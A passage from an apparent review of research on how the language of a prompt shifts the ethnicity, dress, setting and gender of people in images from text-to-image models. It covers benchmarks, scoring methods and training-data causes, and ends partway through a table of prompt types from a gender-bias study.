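Mittal, Sudan and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Text-to-Image Generative Bias across Indic Languages*, extended this kind of test to thirty Indic languages in ten scripts. They used captions of everyday photographs from the COCO dataset instead of single nouns. Most of these captions already had machine translations. They generated images from the captions with Stable Diffusion 1.5, AltDiffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E 3. BLIP-2 then captioned each image in English, and the team scored how closely the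 new caption matched the meaning of the original English one, with 100 as a perfect match.

Stable Diffusion scored 64.5 with English prompts and, on average, 56.6 points lower with prompts in Indic languages, so its images kept almost none of the original meaning. Midjourney lost 52.2 points and AltDiffusion 42.2, but DALL-E 3 lost only 13.6. Poor translation is unlikely to explain such large losses, because the same captions worked in DALL-E 3 and proficient speakers rated most of a sample of the translations as close to the English.

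Mittal and colleagues found that the pictures were full of Indian motifs. For a Punjabi prompt about a swan, Stable Diffusion drew three men in turbans and AltDiffusion drew a couple, with the man in a turban. Midjourney drew stereotypically Indian women for the Hindi for "a man in a brown jacket". Sanskrit prompts produced Hindu gods in Stable Diffusion, and prompts in Arabic script often produced burqas and niqabs. Stable Diffusion and AltDiffusion also drew many people of Indian appearance when the prompt didn't mention people.

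These examples concern ethnicity and dress more directly than anything in CulText2I, but they are observations from looking through the images, without counts for each language. Most also come from models that failed to capture the prompt's meaning. The men in turbans are a stereotype of Punjabi speakers, and a user would have good reason to object to them, but these images can't show how the model would depict a person if it interpreted a Punjabi prompt correctly.

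DALL-E 3 provides better evidence of a cultural shift because its pictures usually showed what the caption described but changed the setting, adding details such as temples or ghats, the steps that lead down to a river in many Indian cities. The service's rewriting of prompts may be responsible for some of these additions. DALL-E 3 did badly in a few languages, including Santali, where it scored 10.9. When the researchers gave ChatGPT prompts in those languages, it recognized the language or script, apparently without understanding the text, and had DALL-E 3 draw a scene from the associated culture. This is the same kind of generic collision that the early models produced in Hebrew, although DALL-E 3 is far more capable.

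Script matters separately from language. Midjourney produced very similar images across languages written in Devanagari. The benchmark includes Kashmiri in two scripts, and the version of AltDiffusion trained on nine languages scored 26.0 with Devanagari and 17.3 with Arabic script. Those nine languages include Arabic but not Hindi, so familiarity with the script can't be the whole explanation. The machine translations into the two scripts may also have differed in wording.

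### More recent benchmarks

*NeoBabel* (2025) introduces a multilingual image generator and a score for how similar a model's images are when it gets the same prompt in several languages. The score uses two image encoders: EVA-CLIP, which was trained on images with text and mainly captures what a scene contains, and DINOv2, which is more sensitive to visual form. The model has about two billion parameters but was more consistent than the larger Janus Pro 7B and BLIP3-o 8B. The paper concludes that training data and methods matter more than size. The score counts every difference between languages as a fault, so a model that drew local houses for each language would score lower than one that drew American houses for all of them.

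*On the Limitations of Cross-Lingual Consistency in Multilingual Text-to-image Generation* (August 2026) introduced LingT2I, which has the most prompts of these benchmarks, about 33,000 in ten widely used languages. It tests both image content and the rendering of written text within images. The study found that performance varied across languages and that no language did best on every aspect of the task. It also found patterns in the images specific to each language, which it links to the language's cultural context, so the problem did not end with the models of 2022 and 2023.

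By contrast, Shi and colleagues recently found that multilingual models often return culturally neutral or slightly English-looking pictures for translated prompts. AltDiffusion showed a similar pattern in CulText2I, where its errors tended towards American and German imagery. An encoder that represents translations more similarly may remove both the stereotype and the local detail. The 2026 study by Holtermann and colleagues focuses more on people, using prompts in fourteen languages covering 171 cultures, but those prompts name the culture and so are not neutral.

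## When the prompt's language and the identity it names disagree

A Finnish prompt that asks for a picture of a German person names an identity that doesn't match the prompt's language. Nearly every prompt that Holtermann and colleagues used has this kind of mismatch.

They took their list of identities from SeeGULL, a dataset of written stereotypes about people from 178 countries. After merging duplicates such as "Nepali" and "Nepalese", they had 171 identities, most of them nationalities. They combined each one with "person", "woman" and "man" and put each combination into three templates: "A photo of a German person", "A German person" and "A photorealistic image of a German person". This gave 171 × 3 × 3 = 1,539 English prompts. One native speaker of each language checked the translations into Russian, German, French, Italian, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Amharic, Chinese, Turkish, Korean,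 Japanese and Finnish.

The team ran the prompts through AltDiffusion, Kandinsky 2.1 and 3, Stable Diffusion 2.1, XL and 3, and FLUX.1-dev. They generated one image per prompt, always with the same seed, about 151,000 in total. A single image is weak evidence about a prompt, so the results depend on averages over many prompts.

### Comparing each picture with two averages

The Surface-over-Semantics score, or SoS score, compares pictures only with other pictures. A CLIP image encoder turns each one into a vector. For a picture made from a Finnish prompt for a German person, the team then calculates two averages. The identity average covers every picture whose prompt named a German, in any of the fourteen languages. The language average covers every picture made from a Finnish prompt, whatever identity it named. Both averages pool all seven models, which makes 882 pictures per identity and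 10,773 per language. The score is

SoS = cos(identity average, picture) − cos(language average, picture)

Suppose the picture has a similarity of 0.70 to the German average and 0.76 to the Finnish average. The score is 0.70 − 0.76 = −0.06, so the picture is more typical of Finnish prompts than of prompts for Germans. A positive score would mean the reverse. For each model, language and identity, the team averages the scores of the nine prompts.

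A little geometry makes clearer what the score compares. Suppose each picture's vector is the sum of a common starting point, a shift *a* caused by the named identity and a shift *b* caused by the language, all at right angles to one another. If the shifts for different languages cancel out on average, the identity average is the starting point plus *a*. If the shifts for different identities also cancel out, the language average is the starting point plus *b*. The formula then reduces to

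SoS = (length of identity average − length of language average) / length of picture's vector

which is negative whenever *b* is longer than *a*. Real vectors are messier, but in essence the score compares how far naming an identity moves the pictures with how far changing the language moves them. The movement caused by the language doesn't have to involve ethnicity. If Finnish prompts reliably produced pictures of butterflies, *b* would be long and the scores would be negative.

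Holtermann and colleagues avoided captions because CLIP represents some languages poorly, which could distort a comparison between pictures and text. They also wanted a score for the noisy pictures that models produce from the early layers of a text encoder, for which captions are of little use.

The scores are hard to interpret on their own because a mean of −0.05 can't be converted into a percentage of pictures that ignored the named identity. When the team repeated the analysis with SigLIP, another model trained on images with text, the scores were smaller but the pattern across models and languages was the same. DINOv2, which learned from images alone, gave a similar pattern.

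### What the annotators chose

To check the score against human judgement, the team selected 50 combinations of model, language and identity from across the range of scores. They showed all 450 of the resulting pictures to three annotators with Chinese, German and Indian backgrounds. For each picture, the annotators chose among five cultures: the one named in the prompt, the one matching the prompt's language, and three picked at random. The team took the majority choice as the correct answer.

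The new SoS score matched the annotators' choices on 74.0% of the pictures. CLIPScore, which the team used to compare each picture with English captions for the two main options, matched them on 78.2%. Without the English prompts, SoS did better, at 79.1% against 76.3% for CLIPScore. These figures imply that roughly 80 of the 450 pictures came from English prompts, so SoS's advantage in the other languages is about ten pictures.

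For English, SoS was right only 51% of the time, compared with 86% for CLIPScore. Holtermann and colleagues suggest that English prompts produce more varied pictures, so the average of those pictures is a poor reference. This matters because English is the natural baseline for the other languages.

SoS was more reliable when it favoured the culture matching the prompt's language over the named identity. Annotators agreed with it in 94.8% of those cases, compared with 86.8% for CLIPScore. When SoS favoured the named identity, they agreed in 84.8% of cases, or 94.8% with English excluded.

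The overall accuracy of 74.0% is lower than both of these precision figures. If all three figures covered the same pictures, accuracy would have to lie between the two precision figures. Most likely, the accuracy figure counts pictures that annotators matched with one of the random cultures as errors, while the precision figures exclude them. If so, about one in six pictures from non-English prompts looked like neither of the cultures in conflict.

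The annotators agreed moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.55), and more on the two main options than on the random ones. The results for individual languages are based on about 30 pictures each and don't include Amharic. SoS did clearly better than CLIPScore for Japanese (85% against 74%), Hindi (67% against 56%) and Turkish (96% against 87%). The two metrics tied for Chinese and Korean, which contradicts the paper's statement that CLIPScore did worse in every non-European language.

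### Which models followed the language

AltDiffusion was the only model with a positive mean. The paper gives exact means for four of the seven models.

| Model | Text encoder | Mean SoS score |
|---|---|---|
| AltDiffusion | XLM-R fitted to CLIP | 0.05 |
| Kandinsky 3 | Flan-UL2 | −0.007 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | XLM-R fitted to CLIP, plus CLIP | −0.043 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Two CLIP-type encoders | −0.048 |

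The means for Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX were also negative, though none was lower than Stable Diffusion XL's. Kandinsky 2.1 has a multilingual encoder much like AltDiffusion's, yet its mean was among the lowest. A multilingual encoder therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the named identity.

Kandinsky 3's mean near zero could mean that language and identity had about equal influence, or that many of its pictures resembled neither average. Each average pools all seven models, so Kandinsky 3 supplies only a seventh of the pictures in it. If it responds to an unfamiliar language with a style that the other models don't share, its pictures will be unlike both averages and the score will be close to zero. The descriptions of its pictures suggest that it often responded this way.

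AltDiffusion followed the named identity in most languages, except Hindi, Amharic and Finnish. According to the paper, AltDiffusion's training didn't explicitly include those three. But the paper's list of supported languages also omits Turkish, which wasn't an exception, so missing training data can't be the whole explanation. FLUX had strongly negative scores in Korean, Finnish, Japanese and Chinese, but in Amharic it followed the prompt's language less than AltDiffusion did.

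Script only partly predicts which languages have similar scores. Across models and identities, scores correlated at 0.7 for Italian and Spanish, and for English and German. Chinese and Korean also reached 0.7 despite their different scripts, while Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters, reached only 0.3. These correlations compare patterns of scores, not how the pictures look. When the team plotted Stable Diffusion 3's pictures in two dimensions, those from Chinese, Japanese and Korean prompts lay on top of each other. Arabic, Amharic, Hindi and Turkish each formed a separate cluster, and most of the European languages were mixed together. The model may therefore treat a Korean prompt as a cue for something as broad as "East Asian", although a two-dimensional plot leaves out much of the difference between pictures.

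This could partly explain why, across the models, images of Japanese, Singaporean and Chinese people kept the named identity better than most. When a Korean prompt asks for a Japanese person, the language and the named identity may produce similar pictures, so the picture can match the identity even if the language influences it.

In Chinese, Japanese and Hindi, prompts for women had significantly more negative scores than prompts for men or for a "person". In Russian, Turkish and Finnish, prompts for women had the least negative scores. Holtermann and colleagues describe this as a regional pattern, but it doesn't hold for all Asian languages, since Korean showed no significant difference.

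To test whether the effect was limited to pictures of people, the team also requested "a photo of a house a German person lives in", with other identities and wordings, in seven languages. The scores for houses and people correlated at 0.876, which is good evidence that problems occur with the same models and languages for both subjects. The correlation is less informative about the size of the effect on houses, because two sets of scores can be closely correlated even when one is much higher than the other. The house prompts also still mention a person.

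The scores varied somewhat with the wording of the template. Correlations between the three templates ranged from 0.88 to 0.90, and the average absolute difference was about 0.025. That is small enough to preserve the broad pattern, but it is half of AltDiffusion's mean and more than three times Kandinsky 3's, so small differences for a particular nationality in a particular language are not very meaningful.

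### A quarter of the pairs had to be "strong"

The paper's main result is that every model except AltDiffusion has a "strong" surface tendency in two to six languages. Holtermann and colleagues call a tendency strong if the median SoS score for that model and language is in the lowest quarter of the medians for all model-language pairs.

Seven models and fourteen languages make 98 pairs, so about 25 had to count as strong. If every model became much better at following the named identity, the lowest quarter would still count as strong. A pair just outside that quarter could have a clearly negative score and not count as strong. The number of strong languages for each model also depends on the other models in the study.

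Six of the seven models had at least two of those 25 pairs each, although the definition would have allowed all 25 to come from two or three bad models. One unusual model is therefore unlikely to explain the results. The negative means are more direct evidence because they don't depend on the cutoff.

### Snow, sarees and blood

A negative score only indicates that a picture resembles others made from prompts in the same language. To find what those pictures had in common, the team asked Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, to "Describe this image in detail". They then split the descriptions into words and looked for words that were unusually common for one image model in one language.

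For this they used the Fighting Words method, which compares a word's odds of appearing in one set of texts with its odds in the others. It divides the difference in log-odds by its estimated uncertainty to give a z-score, so a rare word can't reach the top of the list through a couple of chance appearances. The team reduced the weight of words that were common everywhere and kept the ten words with the highest z-scores for each pair.

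One annotator then looked at 300 pictures and chose from six candidate words for each. The annotator confirmed 96.4% of the words the method had assigned, after the team had removed words that are hard to judge by eye, such as "mood". The descriptions are fairly reliable about what they mention, though the test couldn't reveal much about what they missed.

| Prompt language | Model | Distinctive words | Share of pictures |
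|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | Stable Diffusion | trees | over 68% |
| Amharic | Stable Diffusion 3 | arid, sandy, bush and similar | over 20% |
| Hindi | AltDiffusion | saree | over 16% |
| Hindi | AltDiffusion | Indian | over 19% |
| Chinese | Kandinsky 2.1 | blood | over 24% |
| Hindi, Japanese, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Amharic | Kandinsky 3 | butterflies, fantastical, dreamlike and similar | over 30% |

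Finnish prompts often produced snowy forests. None of the prompts mentioned a landscape, and only a few named a Finn, so the language is the obvious source of the setting. The Hindi result is closer to a change in apparent ethnicity. The prompts named randomly chosen nationalities, so the sarees and Indian-looking people are what one would expect if the prompt's language were acting as an ethnic cue. Similar associations appeared in every model except Kandinsky 3, even in AltDiffusion, which followed named identities best overall.

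Images with blood or butterflies are harder to classify. Kandinsky 2.1 also drew people with blood and scars for Japanese, Korean and Arabic prompts, which the team considers a safety concern. If a Chinese prompt for a Ghanaian woman produces someone covered in blood, that is a serious problem, but the picture hasn't necessarily made her look Chinese. Kandinsky 3 produced dreamlike pictures for six languages from very different cultures, so they look more like a general response to unfamiliar text than a stereotype about the speakers of any one language. Pictures were also darker for European languages than for Chinese and Hindi.

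Holtermann and colleagues also compared the distinctive words with a list of visual stereotypes. They single out FLUX's Chinese pictures, which covered 61.9% of the stereotypes listed for Chinese people. The printed list has 21 words, so the percentage corresponds to 13 of them turning up, not to the share of pictures that were stereotypical. The list includes recognisable stereotypes like "rice" and "tea", but also words like "bright", "clear", "left" and "girl", which could appear in a description of almost any picture. It also contains both "blonde" and "brunette".

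The list for Finnish has one word, "sauna", so a set of pictures could score only 0% or 100%. FLUX's Finnish pictures scored 0% because "sauna" was not among their distinctive words, and their snowy forests didn't count. Nearly half of the eight Turkish words, including "angry", "fiery" and "violent", express much the same idea.

These oddities come from the way the list was made. In *ViSAGe*, Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024) started with 1,994 attributes from SeeGULL and asked annotators in the United States which of them an image could show. They kept the 385 on which all three annotators for a word agreed. About 30 identities had only one visual attribute, while Australians had 63. Coverage rates are therefore not comparable across languages, and a low rate may simply mean that the list is short or doesn't fit.

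The paper's claim that negative SoS scores go together with stereotypes is less well supported than the word lists might suggest. The paper mainly examines pairs with surface tendencies and does not report the correlation between score and stereotype coverage. Establishing the link would require showing that pairs with positive scores produce fewer stereotypes.

Images with positive SoS scores probably still contain stereotypes, because a model can follow the named identity and reproduce a stereotype of it. Jha and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 English prompts such as "a photo of a Mexican person" and asked people which attributes they could see in the images. Attributes stereotypically linked to a nationality were about three times as likely to appear as random ones. When "poor" was offered as an attribute for a picture of a Bangladeshi person, annotators selected it about half the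 time.

### When the model can't read "German"

The Finnish word for "German" is "saksalainen". A model trained mostly on English captions may not have learned it. If it draws a Finnish-looking person in a snowy forest, it may have responded to the prompt's language without recognizing the request for a German. The SoS score does not distinguish this case from one in which the model recognized both cues and gave more weight to the language.

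Both failures give the user the wrong image, but the difference matters to anyone trying to fix it. A model that doesn't understand the word needs better training in Finnish, whereas a model that understands it and still draws a Finn has an ethnic association strong enough to override a direct instruction. Saxon and Wang's generic collisions, where a model draws similar scenery whatever the noun, suggest that older models often didn't understand the words they were given.

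One useful control would keep the Finnish sentence but write the identity in English. If the person then looked German, the model had probably failed to interpret the Finnish word. Another would name a different nationality in English, to check that the picture changes to match. Mixed sentences are unnatural, so these controls wouldn't settle every case, but they would help separate the two explanations.

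The study also has no neutral condition. Every prompt, including the English ones, names an identity, so the results can't show what a model draws when the prompt is just "a person" in Finnish. The prompt's language may have more influence there if the model recognizes identity words, since no named identity competes with it. If the model doesn't recognize the word for "German", removing it may change very little.

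Newer models can still fail to understand prompts in some languages. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values Are Generated?*, asked HiDream-O1, a recent open model, for a married couple spending their leisure time. It drew such a couple for the English and Chinese prompts but not for the Thai and Hindi ones. In languages the tested systems can handle, naming a country seems to influence the picture whichever language the prompt is in. Changing the setting from the United States to China raised the pictures' hierarchy score by 0.31 with English prompts and 0.28 with Chinese ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score measures how people in the picture treat each other, so it doesn't show whether their apparent ethnicity also follows the named country.

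## Where the link between a language and an appearance is learned

People mostly caption pictures of the people and places around them, in their own language. In a large collection of captioned pictures, a caption's language is therefore a clue to what the picture shows. A model trained on such a collection can learn this association along with the meanings of the words, even if no one intends it to.

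### Where captioned pictures come from

The developers of Stable Diffusion and AltDiffusion trained both models on parts of LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned web images. Ye and colleagues count 2.32 billion pairs with English captions and 2.26 billion with captions in more than a hundred other languages. The sorting software couldn't identify the language of the remaining captions with confidence. *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper that introduced the collection, reports that ten languages, most of them European or East Asian, account for 56% of the multilingual part. Finnish is far rarer. For *Translation-Enhanced Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), researchers downloaded about 5.1 million Finnish pairs, or roughly 0.2% of the multilingual part.

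Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, investigated which places the pictures show. They searched a cleaned version of LAION for captions that mention any of twenty common things, such as a house, a road or a wedding dress. They used Google's Gemini model to find any place named in each caption and match it to a country, then discarded pictures that didn't show the thing mentioned. The table gives each continent's percentage of the captions that named a place.

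| Caption language | North America | South America | Europe | Asia | Africa | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.8 | 1.6 | 30.8 | 16.7 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| Spanish | 18.0 | 26.4 | 40.9 | 11.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Greek | 20.2 | 3.6 | 47.4 | 21.6 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Japanese | 14.7 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 70.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Hindi | 2.8 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 92.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

A Japanese or Hindi caption is a strong clue to where a picture comes from, stronger than a Greek or Spanish one. The Hindi figures rest on only five things, because the others had too few captions. Four of the five (house, hotel, bedroom and apartment) would appear in property or hotel advertisements, which are naturally local. About 60% of the non-English captions named no place. The study didn't look at faces, and the closest it came to clothing was wedding dresses and jewellery, so it is good evidence about places but only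 indirect evidence about what the people in the pictures look like.

Web images with English captions also differ visually from those with captions in other languages. Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two groups, using 100,000 images from each. It correctly classified 67% of new images, where chance would give 50%. The margin is modest, but the task was hard because copies of one picture can appear with captions in several languages, and the non-English group included both French and Korean captions. Some of the images that were easiest to classify contained logos or other writing, so part of the difference has nothing to do with people or places.

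The captions also differ in content. Nguyen and colleagues ran the English and non-English captions through the same translation model and compared them with MAUVE, a measure of how similar two collections of text are. Two samples from the same group scored about 0.96, while an English sample and a non-English one scored 0.616. *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (2023) reports that sets of captions in several languages mention 46.0% more objects than sets in one language.

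English captions make up about a third of the raw web data that Nguyen and colleagues studied, but most of what remains after filtering. Developers often keep only the image-caption pairs that a model such as CLIP scores as a good match, and these models tend to give English captions higher scores. When the team translated every caption into English before filtering, most of the captions that passed were originally in other languages. The usual filter therefore removes many examples from which a model could have learned the vocabulary of other languages.

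### Foreign text in English collections

A collection labelled "English" can still contain other languages, because the sorting is rough. The samples printed in *LAION-5B* include "Peugeot 308 2013 sedan" in the multilingual part and an English headline about a pop singer among the captions of uncertain language. Some foreign text has probably been sorted into the English part too, and Nguyen and colleagues note that a single web caption may mix languages. Neither paper measures how much foreign text the English part contains.

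CLIP's test results suggest that even a mostly English model learns something from such text. Its accuracy with Chinese category names was only 1.9%, but that is well above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 categories. When Chen and colleagues tested whether it could find the right photograph for a Chinese caption, the photograph was among its top ten out of 1,000 in 4.0% of cases, against 1% by chance. CLIP's training data evidently included some Chinese, but far too little for it to understand the language.

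### How a language becomes a clue to a garment

Suppose a collection contains 101,000 pictures whose captions say only "a woman", in English or in Hindi. These numbers are invented.

| Caption language | Woman in a sari | Woman in other clothes | Share in saris |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 500 | 99,500 | 0.5% |
| Hindi | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Both | 800 | 100,200 | 0.8% |

More images of saris have English captions than Hindi ones. But the chance that an image shows a sari is 30% if its caption is in Hindi, compared with 0.8% for an English caption with the same meaning.

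CLIP's training, which matches captions to pictures, rewards an encoder for using this difference. The ideal score for a pair depends on this ratio:

chance of the picture given the caption / chance of the picture overall

For a Hindi caption, the ratio is 0.30/0.008, or about 38, for a woman in a sari, and 0.70/0.992, or about 0.7, for a woman in other clothes. If a batch contains one picture of each kind and one of them is the true match, the sari picture is about 53 times as likely to be the match, so an encoder that ignored the caption's language would make more mistakes.

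An image generator trained on the same collection would learn to draw a sari for about 30% of Hindi prompts. The usual exaggeration of the prompt's influence, set by the number α, then pushes that share up. In an idealized calculation, the odds of a sari become

(odds with the prompt)^α / (odds without the prompt)^(α − 1)

With the Hindi prompt, the odds of a sari are 300/700, or 0.43. Without it, they are 800/100,200, or 0.008. If α is 2, the odds become about 23 to 1, so 96% of the Hindi pictures would show a sari. For English prompts, the share would fall from 0.5% to 0.3%. Real generators follow this formula only loosely, but the example shows how an association that holds less than a third of the time could appear in nearly all the generated pictures.

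The example assumes that the captions don't mention clothes. If a caption said "a woman in a sari", its language would add little. But real captions often leave out what a picture looks like. *Translation-Enhanced Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation* notes that LAION captions tend to use specific names such as "Messi" and "the national stadium", where captions written for research would say "a football player" or "a stadium". In a Finnish caption, "the national stadium" is probably the one in Helsinki, so a model would understand the caption less well if it ignored the language.

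### What each kind of encoder can pick up

CLIP's tokenizer falls back on bytes for characters outside its list, which makes an unfamiliar script easy for the encoder to recognize but hard to understand. Every letter of Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, takes up three bytes, and the first two are always one of the same two pairs. These pairs recur throughout any Hindi sentence, whatever its meaning. An encoder can learn to associate this pattern with certain pictures without knowing any Hindi words. If Midjourney's encoder works in a similar way, this would also explain why Midjourney drew such similar pictures for different languages written in Devanagari.

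Multilingual encoders that imitate an English one learn from translated text, which breaks the link between a language and a place. For the nine-language version of AltCLIP, Chen and colleagues used about 10 million machine-translated captions per language, along with about 5 million sentence pairs translated by people. If someone translated all 100,000 English captions in the invented table into Hindi and added them to the collection, the Hindi row would have 800 saris among 101,000 pictures. The share would drop from 30% to 0.8%, so a caption's being in Hindi would barely predict the clothes in the picture. This fits the homoglyph experiments, where M-CLIP, an encoder trained on translated captions, showed no significant association between scripts and cultures.

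AltCLIP's training had a second stage, though, which used about 100 million captioned images. The data included a random sample of LAION's multilingual captions, which people had written for their own pictures. In the Chinese and English version of the model, this stage raised the accuracy of sorting photographs in Chinese only slightly, from 58.2% to 59.6%. But the encoder could also have learned the links between languages and places that the translations had left out.

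Imitation may also be incomplete. AltCLIP's training matches one summary vector per sentence, but the image generator uses the vectors of individual tokens, so two translations could have nearly the same summary vector and still have different token vectors. *Investigating the Effect of Parallel Data in the Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) describes a stricter method for a model that answers questions about images. It trains the last six layers of XLM-R to reproduce an English encoder's vectors token by token, which first requires working out which tokens in the two texts correspond.

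Language-model encoders learn from text alone, but they can still learn to associate a language with a country, since Hindi texts mention Delhi more often than Helsinki. The image generator then has to learn what those associations look like. Some of these encoders also have gaps in their vocabulary. The T5 encoder in DeepFloyd IF, for example, lacks Chinese characters, so it is unlikely to distinguish one Chinese word from another.

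The link can also form in the generator, whichever encoder is used. When Ye and colleagues retrained Stable Diffusion's generator for AltDiffusion, they froze the encoder and used LAION's English captions plus 1.8 billion captions in other languages, which were not translations. They first adjusted only the parts of the generator that read the text vectors, then all of it. Even if the encoder had treated all languages nearly alike, the generator could have learned to use whatever trace of the language remained.

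### Gender and racial bias in multilingual encoders

Training on translations can also carry stereotypes from English into other languages. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, looked for bias in three multilingual versions of CLIP: M-CLIP, NLLB-CLIP, whose text encoder comes from Meta's translation model, and CAPIVARA-CLIP, which its developers adapted for languages such as Portuguese, Hindi and Xhosa. They compared about 11,000 portraits, balanced by gender and by seven racial categories, with captions in ten languages. Some captions concerned crime, and others came in opposing pairs, such as "photo of a trustworthy person" and its negative. If p(A) and p(B) are a caption's average similarities to the portraits of two groups, then

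skew = the larger of |p(A) − p(B)| / p(B) and |p(B) − p(A)| / p(A)

A skew of 0 means that the caption fits both groups equally well.

The paper concludes that every multilingual model has a stronger gender bias than its English counterpart, and that NLLB-CLIP's shared encoder carries English stereotypes into languages without grammatical gender. Its results only partly support the first claim. For English captions about crime, M-CLIP had a gender skew of 0.87, compared with 0.23 for an English CLIP model of the same size. CAPIVARA-CLIP had 1.00, compared with 0.45 for a comparable OpenCLIP model. For NLLB-CLIP, the text reports a gender skew of 2.58, but both results tables show 0.07, far below the matching CLIP model's 1.19. The table that lists each language separately shows 2.58 as NLLB-CLIP's racial skew.

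The measure can also exaggerate differences because it divides by an average similarity. If that average is close to zero, a tiny difference produces a huge skew. NLLB-CLIP's racial skew for crime in Finnish is 17.27, as if the caption were eighteen times as similar to one group's faces as to another's. This is more likely due to a small denominator than to an extreme stereotype about race in Finnish.

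The M-CLIP and CAPIVARA-CLIP results are still a warning that supporting more languages doesn't make an encoder fairer. But the audit tests which faces the encoders associate with crime or trustworthiness, not with a language such as Hindi or Finnish. Comparing the same portraits with "a photo of a person" in each language could test that too.

### Pictures from unfinished text vectors

A text encoder passes a prompt through a stack of layers, each of which revises the tokens' vectors. Holtermann and colleagues used Diffusion Lens to find out where in the stack a prompt's language gains its influence. They took the vectors from every fourth layer, normalized them, and gave them to the image generator in place of the final layer's vectors. They tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has an OpenCLIP encoder, and Kandinsky 3, which has Flan-UL2, in all of the study's languages except English. They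 generated images from four seeds for each prompt and sampled layer.

The researchers rated the pictures with the SoS score, which is negative when the prompt's language outweighs the named identity. Because early layers often give abstract noise, they calculated new averages for each layer and model. The scores started only slightly below zero, except for Amharic in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and became more negative in later layers. From about layer 20 in Kandinsky 3, scores for European languages moved back towards zero, while those for most Asian languages kept falling.

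Holtermann and colleagues cite earlier research which found that language models process meaning mainly in their later layers. They suggest that an encoder with too little exposure to a language relies on surface cues in those layers instead.

The scores near zero in the early layers are weak evidence for this. A noisy picture resembles neither a Finn nor a German, so its two similarities will be about equal whatever information the encoder has extracted. The scores should move away from zero somewhat once the pictures show anything at all. The split in Kandinsky 3 is stronger evidence, because the generator and the layers are the same for both groups of languages. For the European languages, the later layers seem to make the named identity more visible. For the Asian ones, the falling scores may partly reflect the butterflies and dreamlike scenes that Kandinsky 3 draws for unfamiliar scripts.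 If so, the experiment shows that the language gains influence, but not that the people in the pictures look more like its speakers.

### Poor understanding or a learned correlation

A picture may reflect the prompt's language because the encoder can't interpret the prompt and detects only its script or a few typical letter sequences. If so, changing the nationality in the prompt should make little difference, and the problem should shrink as the encoder improves in that language. Languages it can't interpret at all might produce similar pictures even if their speakers have little in common.

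The other explanation is that the model has learned a real correlation from its training data. If so, the pictures should resemble the places where people speak the language. The effect should be stronger for Japanese, whose captions are mostly associated with one continent, than for Greek or English. It should also persist in languages that the model handles well, at least when the prompt doesn't specify the person's appearance.

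Kandinsky 3 fits the first explanation best, because its dreamlike style appeared for six languages with no common culture. If Flan-UL2's vocabulary has gaps like the one in DeepFloyd IF's encoder, these prompts may all have reached the generator as similar strings of unknown symbols. FLUX may also have had trouble processing its prompts. Holtermann and colleagues found that its scores varied little with the named identity, apart from exceptions such as Japanese people and people from Christmas Island.

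A failure to understand the prompts can't explain why Finnish prompts led to snowy forests and Hindi prompts to saris, because failing to process Finnish wouldn't by itself make a model more likely to draw snow. The homoglyph experiments are also evidence against that explanation, since a single Korean letter changed the actress's appearance in a sentence whose other words the model could process.

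The two explanations are compatible, and the same shortage of data can cause both problems. Every Hindi caption contains Devanagari letters, so even a small number of captions gives a model plenty of evidence about which images tend to accompany the script. Any particular Hindi word appears in only a few of those captions, so the model will learn what images with Hindi captions typically look like long before it learns the Hindi word for "German". The correlation then determines what the picture shows, and the model understands the prompt too poorly for the named identity to override it.

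AltDiffusion's tendency to follow the prompt's language in Hindi, Amharic and Finnish can be read this way. Holtermann and colleagues tested the nine-language version, whose translated training text covered only English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Russian, Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Italian. But Chen and colleagues don't say that they limited the captioned images to those nine languages. If Finnish made up 0.2% of the sample, the encoder could have seen 100,000 to 200,000 Finnish captions with their pictures. It could then have learned from them to associate Finnish with snow, but it would have had no translations from which to learn what Finnish words mean.

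German and Turkish are also missing from the nine languages, but AltDiffusion mostly followed the named identity in both, which is a problem for this account. German's similarity to English and its wide use on the web may have helped, but Turkish is less similar to English and less common online. It would be useful to test how well the encoder understands each language. Chen and colleagues evaluated the encoder on a set of captions that exists in German and Turkish, but they published results only for languages it was trained on.

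A comparison with the eighteen-language version of AltDiffusion could help separate the two causes. That version was trained on both translated Hindi text and original Hindi captions. If poor understanding was the main problem, Hindi prompts for a German person should now produce people who look German. If the correlation was strong enough to override words the model understands, the saris could remain or even become more common with the extra Hindi captions. Finnish and Amharic, which are still not among the eighteen languages, would serve as controls for other differences between the two versions.

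## Gender stereotypes across nine languages

A prompt's language can change the apparent gender of the people in a picture, as the "doctor" and "Doktor" pictures showed. Gender needs separate treatment from ethnicity because grammar can mark a person's gender in the prompt, but not their ethnicity. For example, the ordinary German word for an accountant, "Buchhalter", is masculine.

Friedrich and colleagues' MAGBIG (Multilingual Assessment of Gender Bias in Image Generation) covers 150 occupations and 20 adjectives, such as "ambitious" and "sensitive", in nine languages. Arabic, German, Spanish, French and Italian have masculine and feminine nouns for people. English and Japanese mark gender only in pronouns, and Korean and Chinese have no grammatical gender. The study's first version, from 2024, tested MultiFusion and AltDiffusion. The version published in 2025 added three newer models,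 Lumina, MuLan and CogView. The team aimed for 100 recognizable faces per prompt from each model, or about 1.8 million pictures.

### Five kinds of prompt

| Kind of prompt | German example | Languages | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Ein Foto vom Gesicht eines Buchhalters (a photo of the face of an accountant) | 9 | 1,350 |
| Indirect | … einer Person, die Finanzen für andere als Beruf verwaltet (… of a person who manages finances for others as a profession) | 9 | 1,350 |
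| Adjective | … einer sensiblen Person (… of a sensitive person) | 9 | 180 |
| Feminine | … einer Buchhalterin (… of a female accountant) | 5 | 750 |
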